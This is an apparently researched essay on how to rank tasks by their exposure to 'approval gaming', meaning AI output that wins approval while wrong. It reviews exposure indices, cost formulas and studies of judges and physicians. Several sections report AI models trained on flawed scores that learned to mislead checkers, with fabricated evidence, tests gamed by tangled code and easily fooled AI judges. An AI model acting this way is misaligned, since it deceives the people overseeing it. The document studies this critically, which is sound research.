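| D3: Observability | Key information is tacit or physical | All the information is in digital form | 5.8 |
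| D4: Variability | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| D5: Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on one another | A single step | 5.4 |
| D6: Feedback | Rare, late and only about the work as a whole | Immediate and specific to each step | 5.9 |
| D7: Tool access | Complex software that only a person can operate | Text, code or a machine interface | 6.6 |
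| D8: Tangible output | No product separate from the process | A self-contained product that others can inspect | 6.6 |

The index is the average of the eight scores, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

task score = 100 × (average of the eight dimensions − 1) / 9

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. The weights hardly matter, since weighted and unweighted scores correlate at more than 0.999.

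In the May version, the highest-scoring occupations were data entry keyers (71.0), correspondence clerks (68.6), proofreaders (68.6), credit clerks (66.6) and payroll clerks (66.0). Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists scored low relative to how much of their work language models can help with. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute this to the lack of an objective measure of success, settings that are hard to simulate, and feedback that is subjective or long delayed.

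Clerical work and executive decisions fall roughly where the earlier evidence on delay would put them. But the verification and feedback dimensions don't match the four measures neatly. Verification combines how much a checker needs to know with how far checkers agree, and feedback combines how soon results arrive with how detailed they are. No dimension covers outcome noise. Verification and feedback also make up only a quarter of the index, so a task that scored 1 on both and 10 on everything else would have an index of 75, higher than any occupation's average in the May version. Anyone ranking tasks by checkability would therefore need the individual scores rather than the index, and would still have to decide how to weight them.

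The more serious difficulty is how broadly the rubric defines verification. The annotator is supposed to consider AI judges, written grading criteria and any training methods that could plausibly exist within five years. A task can therefore score highly because an AI judge could grade it, even if the judge would be easy to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge had detailed criteria, yet much of the credit it gave was undeserved. The index measures whether developers could produce a training score for a task, so a field where misleading scores are easy to produce might rank as highly feasible and also be among the first where approval gaming appears.

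### One dimension or eight?

A task's scores on the eight dimensions are closely related, which suggests that the dimensions don't measure eight different things. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation, and a single combination explained 69% of it. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of scores rises and falls together, was 0.919. With eight dimensions, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs. Leaving out tool access, which is almost unrelated to the rest, raises the average to about 0.75.

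The features that make a task checkable may tend to occur together in real work. A payroll calculation follows fixed rules, is already in digital form and has a definite answer, so it is easy to simulate and to check, while a negotiation has none of these features. If the features do occur together, one score might be enough to rank most tasks.

The alternative is a halo effect, in which a rater forms a general impression and lets it influence every score. The procedure encourages this because one model scores all eight dimensions in a single response, after reasoning about the task as a whole and predicting which dimension will score lowest. The correlations between tool access and the other dimensions are only −0.03 to 0.26, which is evidence that the halo is not complete. The model can evidently score a task high on one dimension and low on another when the difference is obvious, but it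 might still fail to separate delay from verifiability, which are easier to confuse.

Scoring each dimension in a separate request, without showing the model its other scores, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the correlations fell sharply, the halo effect would be the more likely explanation. Mammograms would be a good test case because their outcomes are late but fairly clear, so a careful annotator should give them a much higher score for verification than for feedback.

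In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (2026), Sudhanshu Rai compared older, well-known scores of how exposed occupations are to AI with simple measures of how much of the work is mental or manual. Two of the most cited scores were largely measures of mental work under another name. The RL Feasibility Index may likewise measure mainly how routine and digital a task is. A checkability rating would need to predict an outcome, such as the false approval rate, better than those two traits alone do.

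### The effect of physical tasks

Mental health counselors are a useful test of the index because the rubric uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested professional judgment. Yet counselors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation.

The likely reason is that physical tasks, which make up 43.9% of the total, score zero. They lower the median occupation's score to 28.9 but should affect counselors less, because counselors spend most of their time talking and writing. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink averaged only the nonphysical tasks, the median rose to 56.4. Counselors score about 35 overall, so they would fall below that median unless more than a third of their tasks were physical. A counselor's work may well score as hard to verify on the index, even though the occupation's overall average doesn't show it.

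Jobs with very different desk work can have the same average score. If half of a technician's tasks are physical and score 0, and the other half are paperwork and score 70, the technician's average is 35. An adviser whose tasks are all desk work and all score 35 also averages 35, although the technician's paperwork is far easier to train an AI on.

The index correlates with an older one mainly because both separate physical jobs from other jobs. For the older index, Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), rated whether a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Across all tasks, occupations' scores on the two indices had a correlation of 0.91 when GPT-4 applied the older rubric and 0.85 when human raters did. With physical tasks left out, these correlations fell to 0.38 and −0.10.

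Removing the physical tasks also changes which occupations stand out. In the revised analysis, 300 occupations scored above the median on one index and below it on the other, but only 33 of them had shown the same pattern before. Some of the new scores mean little because a few manual occupations, such as stone cutters, have only one or two desk tasks.

A ranking of fields should start from tasks, but people in the same occupation may do different tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) accounts for this by combining AI ratings of tasks with a survey in which workers reported what they do, so two people in the same occupation can receive different scores.

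### Can AI annotators be trusted?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, to check whether their results depended on the annotator. Occupation scores from any two of the three models correlated at 0.965 to 0.971. Other researchers have found much less agreement.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models apply the most common exposure rubric to identical tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. One of the three researchers reports in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) that the share of occupations rated highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

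Human experts don't agree very well on such questions either. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 52 AI experts how fully AI could do 844 tasks and how much human involvement each task would need. At least two experts rated each task, and their agreement was only moderate even though extra reviews limited how far their ratings could differ.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
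|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | AI experts | How fully AI can do a task | Krippendorff's alpha 0.539 |
| Shao and colleagues | AI experts | Human involvement needed | Krippendorff's alpha 0.511 |
| Yin and colleagues | Three AI models | Exposure label for a task | Same label on 57% to 73% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Three AI models | Whether a task is physical | Same answer on 93.6% to 95.3% |
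| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Three AI models | Task score | Correlation 0.868 to 0.898 |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Three AI models | Occupation score | Correlation 0.965 to 0.971 |

Annotators' scores can correlate highly even when one annotator is more generous than another, as in Marino and colleagues' comparison with legal experts. GLM-5.3 gave nonphysical tasks an average score of 59.6, while the other two models each averaged about 52, so GLM-5.3 would probably put more tasks above a fixed cutoff.

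Physical tasks also inflate the correlations. Gemini and GPT classified mostly the same tasks as physical and scored them zero, while their scores for the rest averaged about 52. That pattern alone would produce a task-level correlation of about 0.74, even if their scores for non-physical tasks were unrelated. The actual correlation was 0.898. Occupation scores agree even more closely because each averages about 20 tasks, which cancels out many of the random differences.

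The RL index still appears to be more stable than the scores in Yin and colleagues' study. Its average occupation score ranged only from 29.0 to 33.1 across the three models. The detailed rubric may have helped, and so may averaging eight scores instead of choosing one label. The two studies also used different models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric.

For a ranking, the order of tasks matters more than the level of the scores, so an annotator that scored every task too high by the same amount would do no harm. In Yin and colleagues' study, the models' scores differed in more than level. When the researchers used them to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties, one model's scores gave a significant negative effect and another's gave a positive but non-significant one. Raising or stretching all the scores could not have reversed the sign, so the two sets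 of scores must have ranked the counties' exposure differently.

Agreement between models would not prove them right, as Kohli's nine AI judges showed. Yin and colleagues object more specifically that "the approach is circular" (quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*), because AI is being used to measure its own reach. This problem could be worse for checkability, because a model that scores how easily a task can be verified is partly estimating how well AI judges could grade it. If models overestimate AI judges, they will inflate scores most for the tasks that depend on those judges, which are also the tasks where a convincing wrong answer is most likely to pass.

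Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report checking their rubric against confirmed cases of AI deployment, but in the May version they left a comparison with human experts' scores for future work. They also found that job openings fell 2.9% after ChatGPT's release for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's score. That result was marginally significant (p = 0.085), and even a strong effect on hiring would not show that the verification and feedback scores were accurate.

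Researchers can't yet compare exposure scores with what happens to jobs, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out. Checkability is easier to test because delays and review times are already observable for some tasks. GDPval's recorded review times would be a good start if OpenAI published them by occupation. Annotators could then estimate delays in days and checking times in minutes, and researchers could compare these estimates with measured values. A model's estimate that a mammogram's outcome takes two weeks to arrive would be obviously wrong, but nobody can prove that a feedback score of 6 should have been a 4.

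## How can the measures be combined into one ranking?

To rank tasks on one list, someone has to decide how far a strength on one measure makes up for a weakness on another. That decision can affect the ranking as much as the measurements do. For example, a tax authority may take three years to challenge a return, but an accountant might be able to check it in an hour. A screening mammogram can have a fully trained second reader, but two readers together still miss many cancers.

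### Averages, products and the strongest check

The simplest rule is to rank the tasks on each measure and average the ranks. This avoids adding years of delay to dollars of checking cost. However, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that ranking discards information about levels. If bad work comes to light after a minute in one task, a day in another and ten years in a third, the tasks rank 1, 2 and 3, as if the gaps were equal.

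Averaging also assumes that a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. A task with the lowest scores for verification and feedback could therefore still reach 75 out of 100 on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index. Equal weights are still a choice of weights, and the OECD warns that they can hide the lack of any basis for that choice. Equal weights also count related measures twice. Fields with long delays often have noisy outcomes too, so an average of all four measures may penalize them twice for much the same thing.

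Averaging many items also tends to push scores toward the middle. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock gave occupations suitability scores that combine 23 equally weighted factors. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), these scores run only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Multiplying scores still lets a good score partly offset a bad one, but it makes extreme scores count for more. Whether that helps or hurts a task depends on which way the scale runs. Suppose 1 means least exposed to approval gaming and 4 means most exposed. Task A scores 1 and 4 on two measures, and task B scores 2 and 3. Their averages are equal, but their products are 4 and 6, so A looks safer. If the scale is reversed, so that 4 means best protected, A scores 4 and 1 and B scores 3 and 2. The products are still 4 and 6, but a higher number is now better, so B looks safer.

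Multiplying scores therefore means deciding whether one strong safeguard makes a field safe or one weakness makes it risky. In some indices, one weakness is enough to settle the result. In the automation index used in *The atomic structure of work* (2026), for example, high business risk rules out automation however capable the technology is. That rule is reasonable when a firm is deciding what to automate, but in a ranking of approval gaming it would rate a machine-checked proof as high-risk just because nobody will use the theorem for decades.

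The strongest-check rule is the extreme version of the first view. It ranks tasks only by the lowest false approval rate that any single check achieves. A wrong output has to get past every check, so one reliable check that is easy to run is enough to protect a field, even if outcomes are slow to appear and most readers know nothing about the subject.

This rule assumes that somebody runs the check, that it keeps working and that an AI can't learn to exploit it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens when the check stops working. In its numerical example, one organization has an excellent automated checker and catches 99.3% of errors, while another has a weaker one and catches 86.8%. The first organization stops giving its staff routine practice because human skill adds little while the excellent checker works. When the checkers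 fail, the first organization initially catches 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the second.

The excellent checker is still better on average. If detection stayed at those low levels throughout every failure, the first organization would catch more errors overall unless the checkers were out of action more than 19% of the time. But that average is less reassuring if errors arrive mainly during failures. These numbers come from a model, and the closest real evidence that Gan and Gan cite is from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill may not fully explain the drop.

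### A formula for checking cost

Instead of choosing a rule for combining scores, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from an economic theory of what checking costs:

checking cost = expert wage × feedback latency / expertise

Feedback latency is their term for outcome delay, which can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. It multiplies the wage because the cost covers both the hours spent checking and the checker's responsibility for the result for as long as an error could stay hidden. Expertise reduces the cost because an experienced checker can partly foresee the outcome.

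Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour, has an expertise of 2, where a novice has 1, and learns from tests within six minutes (0.1 hours) whether a code change works. The checking cost is 100 × 0.1/2, or $5. A strategy adviser earns $300 an hour, has an expertise of 4, and waits three years, or about 6,000 working hours, to learn whether the advice worked. The checking cost is 300 × 6,000/4, or $450,000. No board would pay that for a review of one memo, so the figure makes more sense as the cost of being accountable for the advice for three years.

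The memo costs 90,000 times as much to check as the code. The difference in latency accounts for a factor of 60,000, and wages and expertise together for only 1.5. Latencies vary so much more than wages that the formula ranks fields almost entirely by delay. The formula is therefore misleading for work that people can check without waiting. For an accountant who earned $100 an hour and had an expertise of 4, a three-year latency would give a checking cost of $150,000 per tax return. To get the $100 that an hour's check really costs, the accountant's expertise would have to be 6,000.

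The formula is more useful for showing why better experts can make checking more expensive. A checker with twice the expertise halves the cost at a given wage. If that checker charges twice as much, the saving disappears, and if they charge three times as much, the cost rises by half. More generally, if wages grow in proportion to expertise raised to a power *ζ*, then

checking cost ∝ latency × expertise^(*ζ* − 1).

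When *ζ* is 1.5, a checker with four times the expertise is faster but earns eight times the wage, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease". Because they don't estimate *ζ*, the formula shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. The formula also leaves out the fact that better experts miss fewer errors, which may make them worth the extra money.

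Outcome noise is also missing. Replacing latency with the time to exposure is one way to include it. In the earlier example, where outcomes took two years but telling two producers apart took 25, the cost would be 12.5 times as high.

The formula's lack of a term for exploitable errors is harder to fix. Catalini and colleagues extend the formula to AI checkers by taking whichever is lower, the cost of a human check or a constant divided by computing power. As computing power grows, AI checks become cheaper, so more tasks appear affordable to verify. But this version selects the cheapest check, whereas the strongest-check rule selects the most reliable one. Catalini and colleagues recognize that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but they put the penalty for this in a separate equation, which describes how AI drifts away from what people intended. The checking cost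 can therefore fall while more errors get through.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) puts detection into the cost. For a task that a worker hands to an AI,

expected cost = *C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *φ*(*s*) × *C*_w.

Here *C*ₐ is the cost of using the AI, *s* is how deeply the worker checks, *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of checking that deeply, *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that the check catches an error, and *C*_w is the cost of redoing the task. Light checks catch obvious errors, and deeper ones may require an independent calculation or an outside expert. If *C*ᵥ(*s*) is *s* + *s*²/2, as in one of the paper's examples, the first half of a full check costs 0.625 and the second half 0.875. The full formula includes a detection term, *φ*(*s*), which Catalini and colleagues' formula lacks, but it has no term for delay or outcome noise.

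### Cheap to automate, unaffordable to check

Catalini and colleagues then sort tasks into four zones by comparing two costs with two limits. Automation is worthwhile if an AI can do the task for less than a person's wage. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone is willing to spend on it.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
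| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm's cheapest option is to use AI output unchecked, because checking it would lose the firm money. Catalini and colleagues give corporate strategy, macroeconomic policy and venture capital as examples of work that is usually too expensive to verify. They call such work "dangerously easy to fake", because an AI can produce persuasive arguments and good short-term figures years before a failure becomes visible.

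AI can already do at least part of each of the eight example tasks cheaply, so their places on the map depend only on whether checking is affordable. Proofs and well-tested code belong in the Safe Industrial Zone, while strategy memos and long-range forecasts belong in the Runaway Risk Zone. Where the other tasks belong depends on the budget for checking, which rises when the people who use AI have to pay for its mistakes. For example, a hospital that patients can sue may pay for a second reading of every mammogram, while the maker of a free app that reads the same images may not pay for any second readings.

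The zones don't account for how good an affordable check is. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak AI judge was cheap but easy to fool.

### Ranking the eight tasks

Comparing the rules requires a score for each task on each measure. The scale below runs from 1 (least exposed to approval gaming) to 4 (most exposed).

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome delay | Within a day | Within a year | Within three years | Longer |
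| Outcome noise | None | Little | Considerable | One outcome proves almost nothing |
| Checker expertise | A program decides | Equal to the producer's | Part of what is needed | A layperson's, or nobody knows enough |
| Checking cost | Almost nothing | Under half the cost of the work | About the cost of the work | No spending settles it before the outcome |

Expertise depends on who does the checking, so the next table names a checker for each task. Scores marked (s) come from a source, such as a measurement or a legal time limit, or from the definition of the task. The other scores are estimates.

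| Task and checker | Delay | Noise | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, checked by a program | 1 (s) | 1 (s) | 1 (s) | 1 (s) |
| Code change, checked by tests and a maintainer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Court brief, checked by opposing counsel | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tax return, checked by the client | 3 (s) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Mammogram, checked by a second radiologist | 3 (s) | 4 (s) | 2 (s) | 3 |
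| Valuation, checked by the client's finance staff | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Strategy memo, checked by directors | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Five-year policy forecast, checked by officials | 4 (s) | 4 | 4 (s) | 4 |

Only 10 of the 32 scores have a source, and seven of those are for the proof and the mammogram. Code changes, briefs, valuations and strategy memos have no sourced scores.

Tied tasks each get the average of the ranks they cover. The tax return ranks 4th on delay, 4th on noise, 7.5th on expertise and 3rd on cost, for an average of 4.6. Multiplying its four scores gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72. The strongest-check rule needs one column for the best check available and another for the check people use, because the best available is often better.

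| Task | Average rank | Product | Position by best available check | Position by best check in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code change | 2.5 | 16 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Court brief | 3.5 | 36 | 4–5 | 3 |
| Tax return | 4.6 | 72 | 2–3 | 5–8 |
| Mammogram | 4.8 | 72 | 4–5 | 4 |
| Valuation | 5.9 | 144 | 6–8 | 5–8 |
| Strategy memo | 6.6 | 192 | 6–8 | 5–8 |
| Policy forecast | 7.1 | 256 | 6–8 | 5–8 |

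The available-check column follows the earlier judgments about whether more spending could settle each task before the outcome. The last column is also mostly estimated, but the mammogram's place in it is based on the large Danish study. In that study, second readers caught about 28% of the cancers that the first reader missed. They missed the other 72%, though many of those may have been impossible for anyone to see. The brief ranks higher on the assumption that opposing counsel catches more than 28% of serious errors.

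The proof comes first under every rule, the code change is always second or tied for second, and the valuation, memo and forecast never rank higher than a tie for fifth. The tax return's rank varies most, from a tie for second if an accountant checks it to a tie for last if only the client does. On Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's revised index, tax preparers have the seventh-highest score of 894 occupations. That score fits the tax return's rank with an accountant's check, which is the best available, but not its rank with the client's check, which is the one in use.

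The OECD recommends testing such rankings with different weights and data. Giving expertise double weight in the average moves the tax return behind the mammogram. Changing any one score by one step can reorder neighboring tasks, but the top two, middle three and bottom three tasks stay in those groups whether the scores are averaged or multiplied. Several wrong estimates at once could move tasks between these groups, and that is a real possibility because so few of the scores have sources.

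Ranking tasks by the best check in use has the strongest rationale for predicting approval gaming, because that check is what a wrong answer must get past. But this ranking leaves half the tasks tied, and the false approval rates it needs are mostly unknown. A workable compromise is to sort tasks by the best check in use and break ties with the average rank. The resulting order is proof, code change, court brief, mammogram, tax return, valuation, strategy memo and policy forecast.

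### The task and its checkers

Ranking whole occupations would hide most of these differences. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes a well-known study that scored 702 US occupations and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. Other researchers, who allowed for the different tasks within each occupation, estimated between 9% and 14% for OECD countries.

The same task description can also mean different work in different occupations. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's rubric, "prepare reports" means formatting tables of numbers for a statistical assistant, but for a chief sustainability officer it means drawing conclusions from qualitative evidence and other people's views. The difficulty of checking also depends on which claim is being checked. Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification* that it is easy to verify that code passes a particular test but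 hard to verify that it meets its specification.

The average rank can change little even when a different checker reads the same output and nearly all the protection against error is lost. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to write a brief that misstates a precedent. Opposing counsel has the training to notice the error and a client who benefits if they do. If the same text goes only to the lawyer's own client, as advice on whether to sue, that client may have neither the training to notice the error nor any reason to suspect one. This change raises the expertise score from 2 to 4. Because the other three scores stay the same, the average rank goes only from 3.5 to 4.5. When ranked by the best check in use, the text drops from third place to a tie for last.

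The named checker must also do the checking. Looking up a citation takes little effort, but many lawyers have filed briefs without doing it. Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on content that AI had made up, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, according to the technology vendor Vaquill (2026). The database includes only cases that came to light, so it is evidence that filers skipped a check, not that courts missed the errors. Lawyers who use specialized research tools still need to read the case, since a study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

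Opposing counsel offers less protection if both sides rely on similar AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI to argue. If each side's review misses 30% of errors and the misses are independent, both miss 9%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.391, the average Kohli found among AI judges, both miss 0.3² + 0.391 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%. A ranking should therefore record who the checkers are and whether they work independently.

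The total work of checking also grows with the number of people who check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who verifies it has to reconstruct it. One good check before release can take less work than having every reader check alone. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated course materials, favored having a named tutor check them before release over leaving the checking to students. It also recommended logging the time spent on each item and the changes made to it, so that the course team would notice if the tutor began to check less carefully.

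## Where have convincing wrong answers already beaten correct ones?

Testing the ranking requires experiments in which people judge AI answers that researchers know to be right or wrong. Few such experiments exist, and they differ in who judged, how long the judges had and what counted as correct. A high false approval rate also doesn't show that wrong answers beat correct ones, because a checker who approves most wrong answers may approve even more of the right ones.

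### Training on approval

The most direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 2024 paper by Wen, Zhong and colleagues that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They trained small language models to earn high scores from a stand-in for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training without saying which were which.

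In the reading task, each question was about a long passage and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The correct answers came from three to five other people who had answered without a time limit.

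In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, most readers could have checked the argument against only part of the passage.

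For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One used a "task-specific" scoring model that imitated earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a "general" scoring model based on users' preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests.

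| Task and training score | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved, so the extra approval can't have come from better answers. The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific score and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it missed.

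The judges were no less careful with the trained models' answers. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained models' errors were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and their made-up evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that could pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

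On the reading questions that the trained model got wrong, readers usually chose the wrong answer over the right one, but only the wrong answer had an advocate. A fairer test is the index *J*, the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. The model was right about half the time both before and after training, in which case *J* equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. With the task-specific score, *J* fell from 0.14 before training to −0.17 after, so readers had become more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one and their verdicts were less accurate than chance. With the general score, *J* fell from 0.18 to 0.04, so readers were only slightly more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

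Only about 35% of the programs were correct to begin with. If that share stayed the same, the published rates imply that wrong programs rose from about 46% to about 60% of approved programs. This estimate is rough because the false approval rates come from only some of the problems.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed scores caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

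### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general score. As in the original, the training score rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model answered B on 88.5% of questions.

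They traced this to the code, which cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The model in training could do little more than guess and defend its guess. The scoring model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the score increased. The model learned to answer the questions, and the original result did not recur.

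In a further run, Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the right answers. Changing the model or the instructions was enough to stop accuracy falling as the score rose, but the researchers did not test which of the two mattered.

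The re-examination corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. It left out the reading experiment with the task-specific score, the only one in which *J* turned negative, although that experiment had the same faults. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues consider these limits less extreme than the fault in the reading task and did not retrain the programming model without them.

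The original paper's first author told the critics that the scoring model wasn't given the passage because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen all of it either. The original researchers also argue that this setup is realistic because people with little time can't check a long text. That is a reasonable defense, since many clients approve work without reading the sources behind it, but it doesn't answer the other criticism. A model that can't see the passage has no way to find the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether training would favor convincing answers when correct ones were available.

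The finding about people is still useful. Readers with the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right. The evidence that ordinary training produces such a model is much weaker, at least for reading tasks. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs with a weak AI judge are now better evidence that a flawed score can reward false claims.

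### Medical answers

Medical expertise makes wrong answers less convincing, but only up to a point. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The correct answers came from the answer keys of four medical question sets.

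With the AI's help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. But in 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%) and kept it in the other 31.

The result depended heavily on whether physicians thought the sources supported the AI's wrong answer. When they thought none did, they gave up their own correct answer in only 2 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in 15 of 23 (65%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 83%, so the true figure could be just below half.

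| Did a source seem to support the AI's answer? | Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | Physician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were more likely to change their minds when a source seemed supportive, whether the AI was right or wrong, but the increase was larger when it was wrong. This does not prove that the sources persuaded them, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign apparent support at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

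Relying on the sources was sensible on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer in the sources, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Nobody had trained this system to win physicians' approval. Such training might teach a model to find sources that only look supportive, which would make apparent support a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

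Other trials also suggest that physicians filter AI errors imperfectly. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several of them, including a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully prevent this. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone. Physicians who could reliably tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones should have beaten the AI alone.

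Laypeople do much worse. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them and said whether each was valid.

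The laypeople accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If "low accuracy" means wrong, *J* is only 0.08, so their approval would have done little to separate good answers from bad. Applied to the full set of 150, these rates would approve 80 high-accuracy answers and 57 low-accuracy ones, so about 42% of the approved answers would be poor. The share is below half only because GPT-3 did well on most of the questions.

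The difference between the 87% and the 81% was not statistically significant, so it does not show that bad AI answers beat good doctors' answers. The doctors' answers were also not a reliable benchmark, since six other physicians who graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source graded the AI lower. The original four apparently knew too, so they may have labeled some adequate AI answers as low in accuracy. A newer model than GPT-3 would make fewer mistakes, but these laypeople's difficulty in spotting mistakes did not depend on how many there were.

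### Legal advice

The legal studies show that people like AI advice, but they don't show how often people like wrong advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 laypeople in the UK, on subjects such as traffic and planning law. Participants who did not know who had written the advice said they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. A second experiment, with 78 new participants, repeated the result. In the third, participants told the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance would predict, so the preference is not simply a failure to notice any difference.

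These experiments measured people's willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was correct. If the AI's advice was as good as the lawyers' and easier to follow, preferring it was reasonable. The experiments would show a crossover only if the AI's advice was worse.

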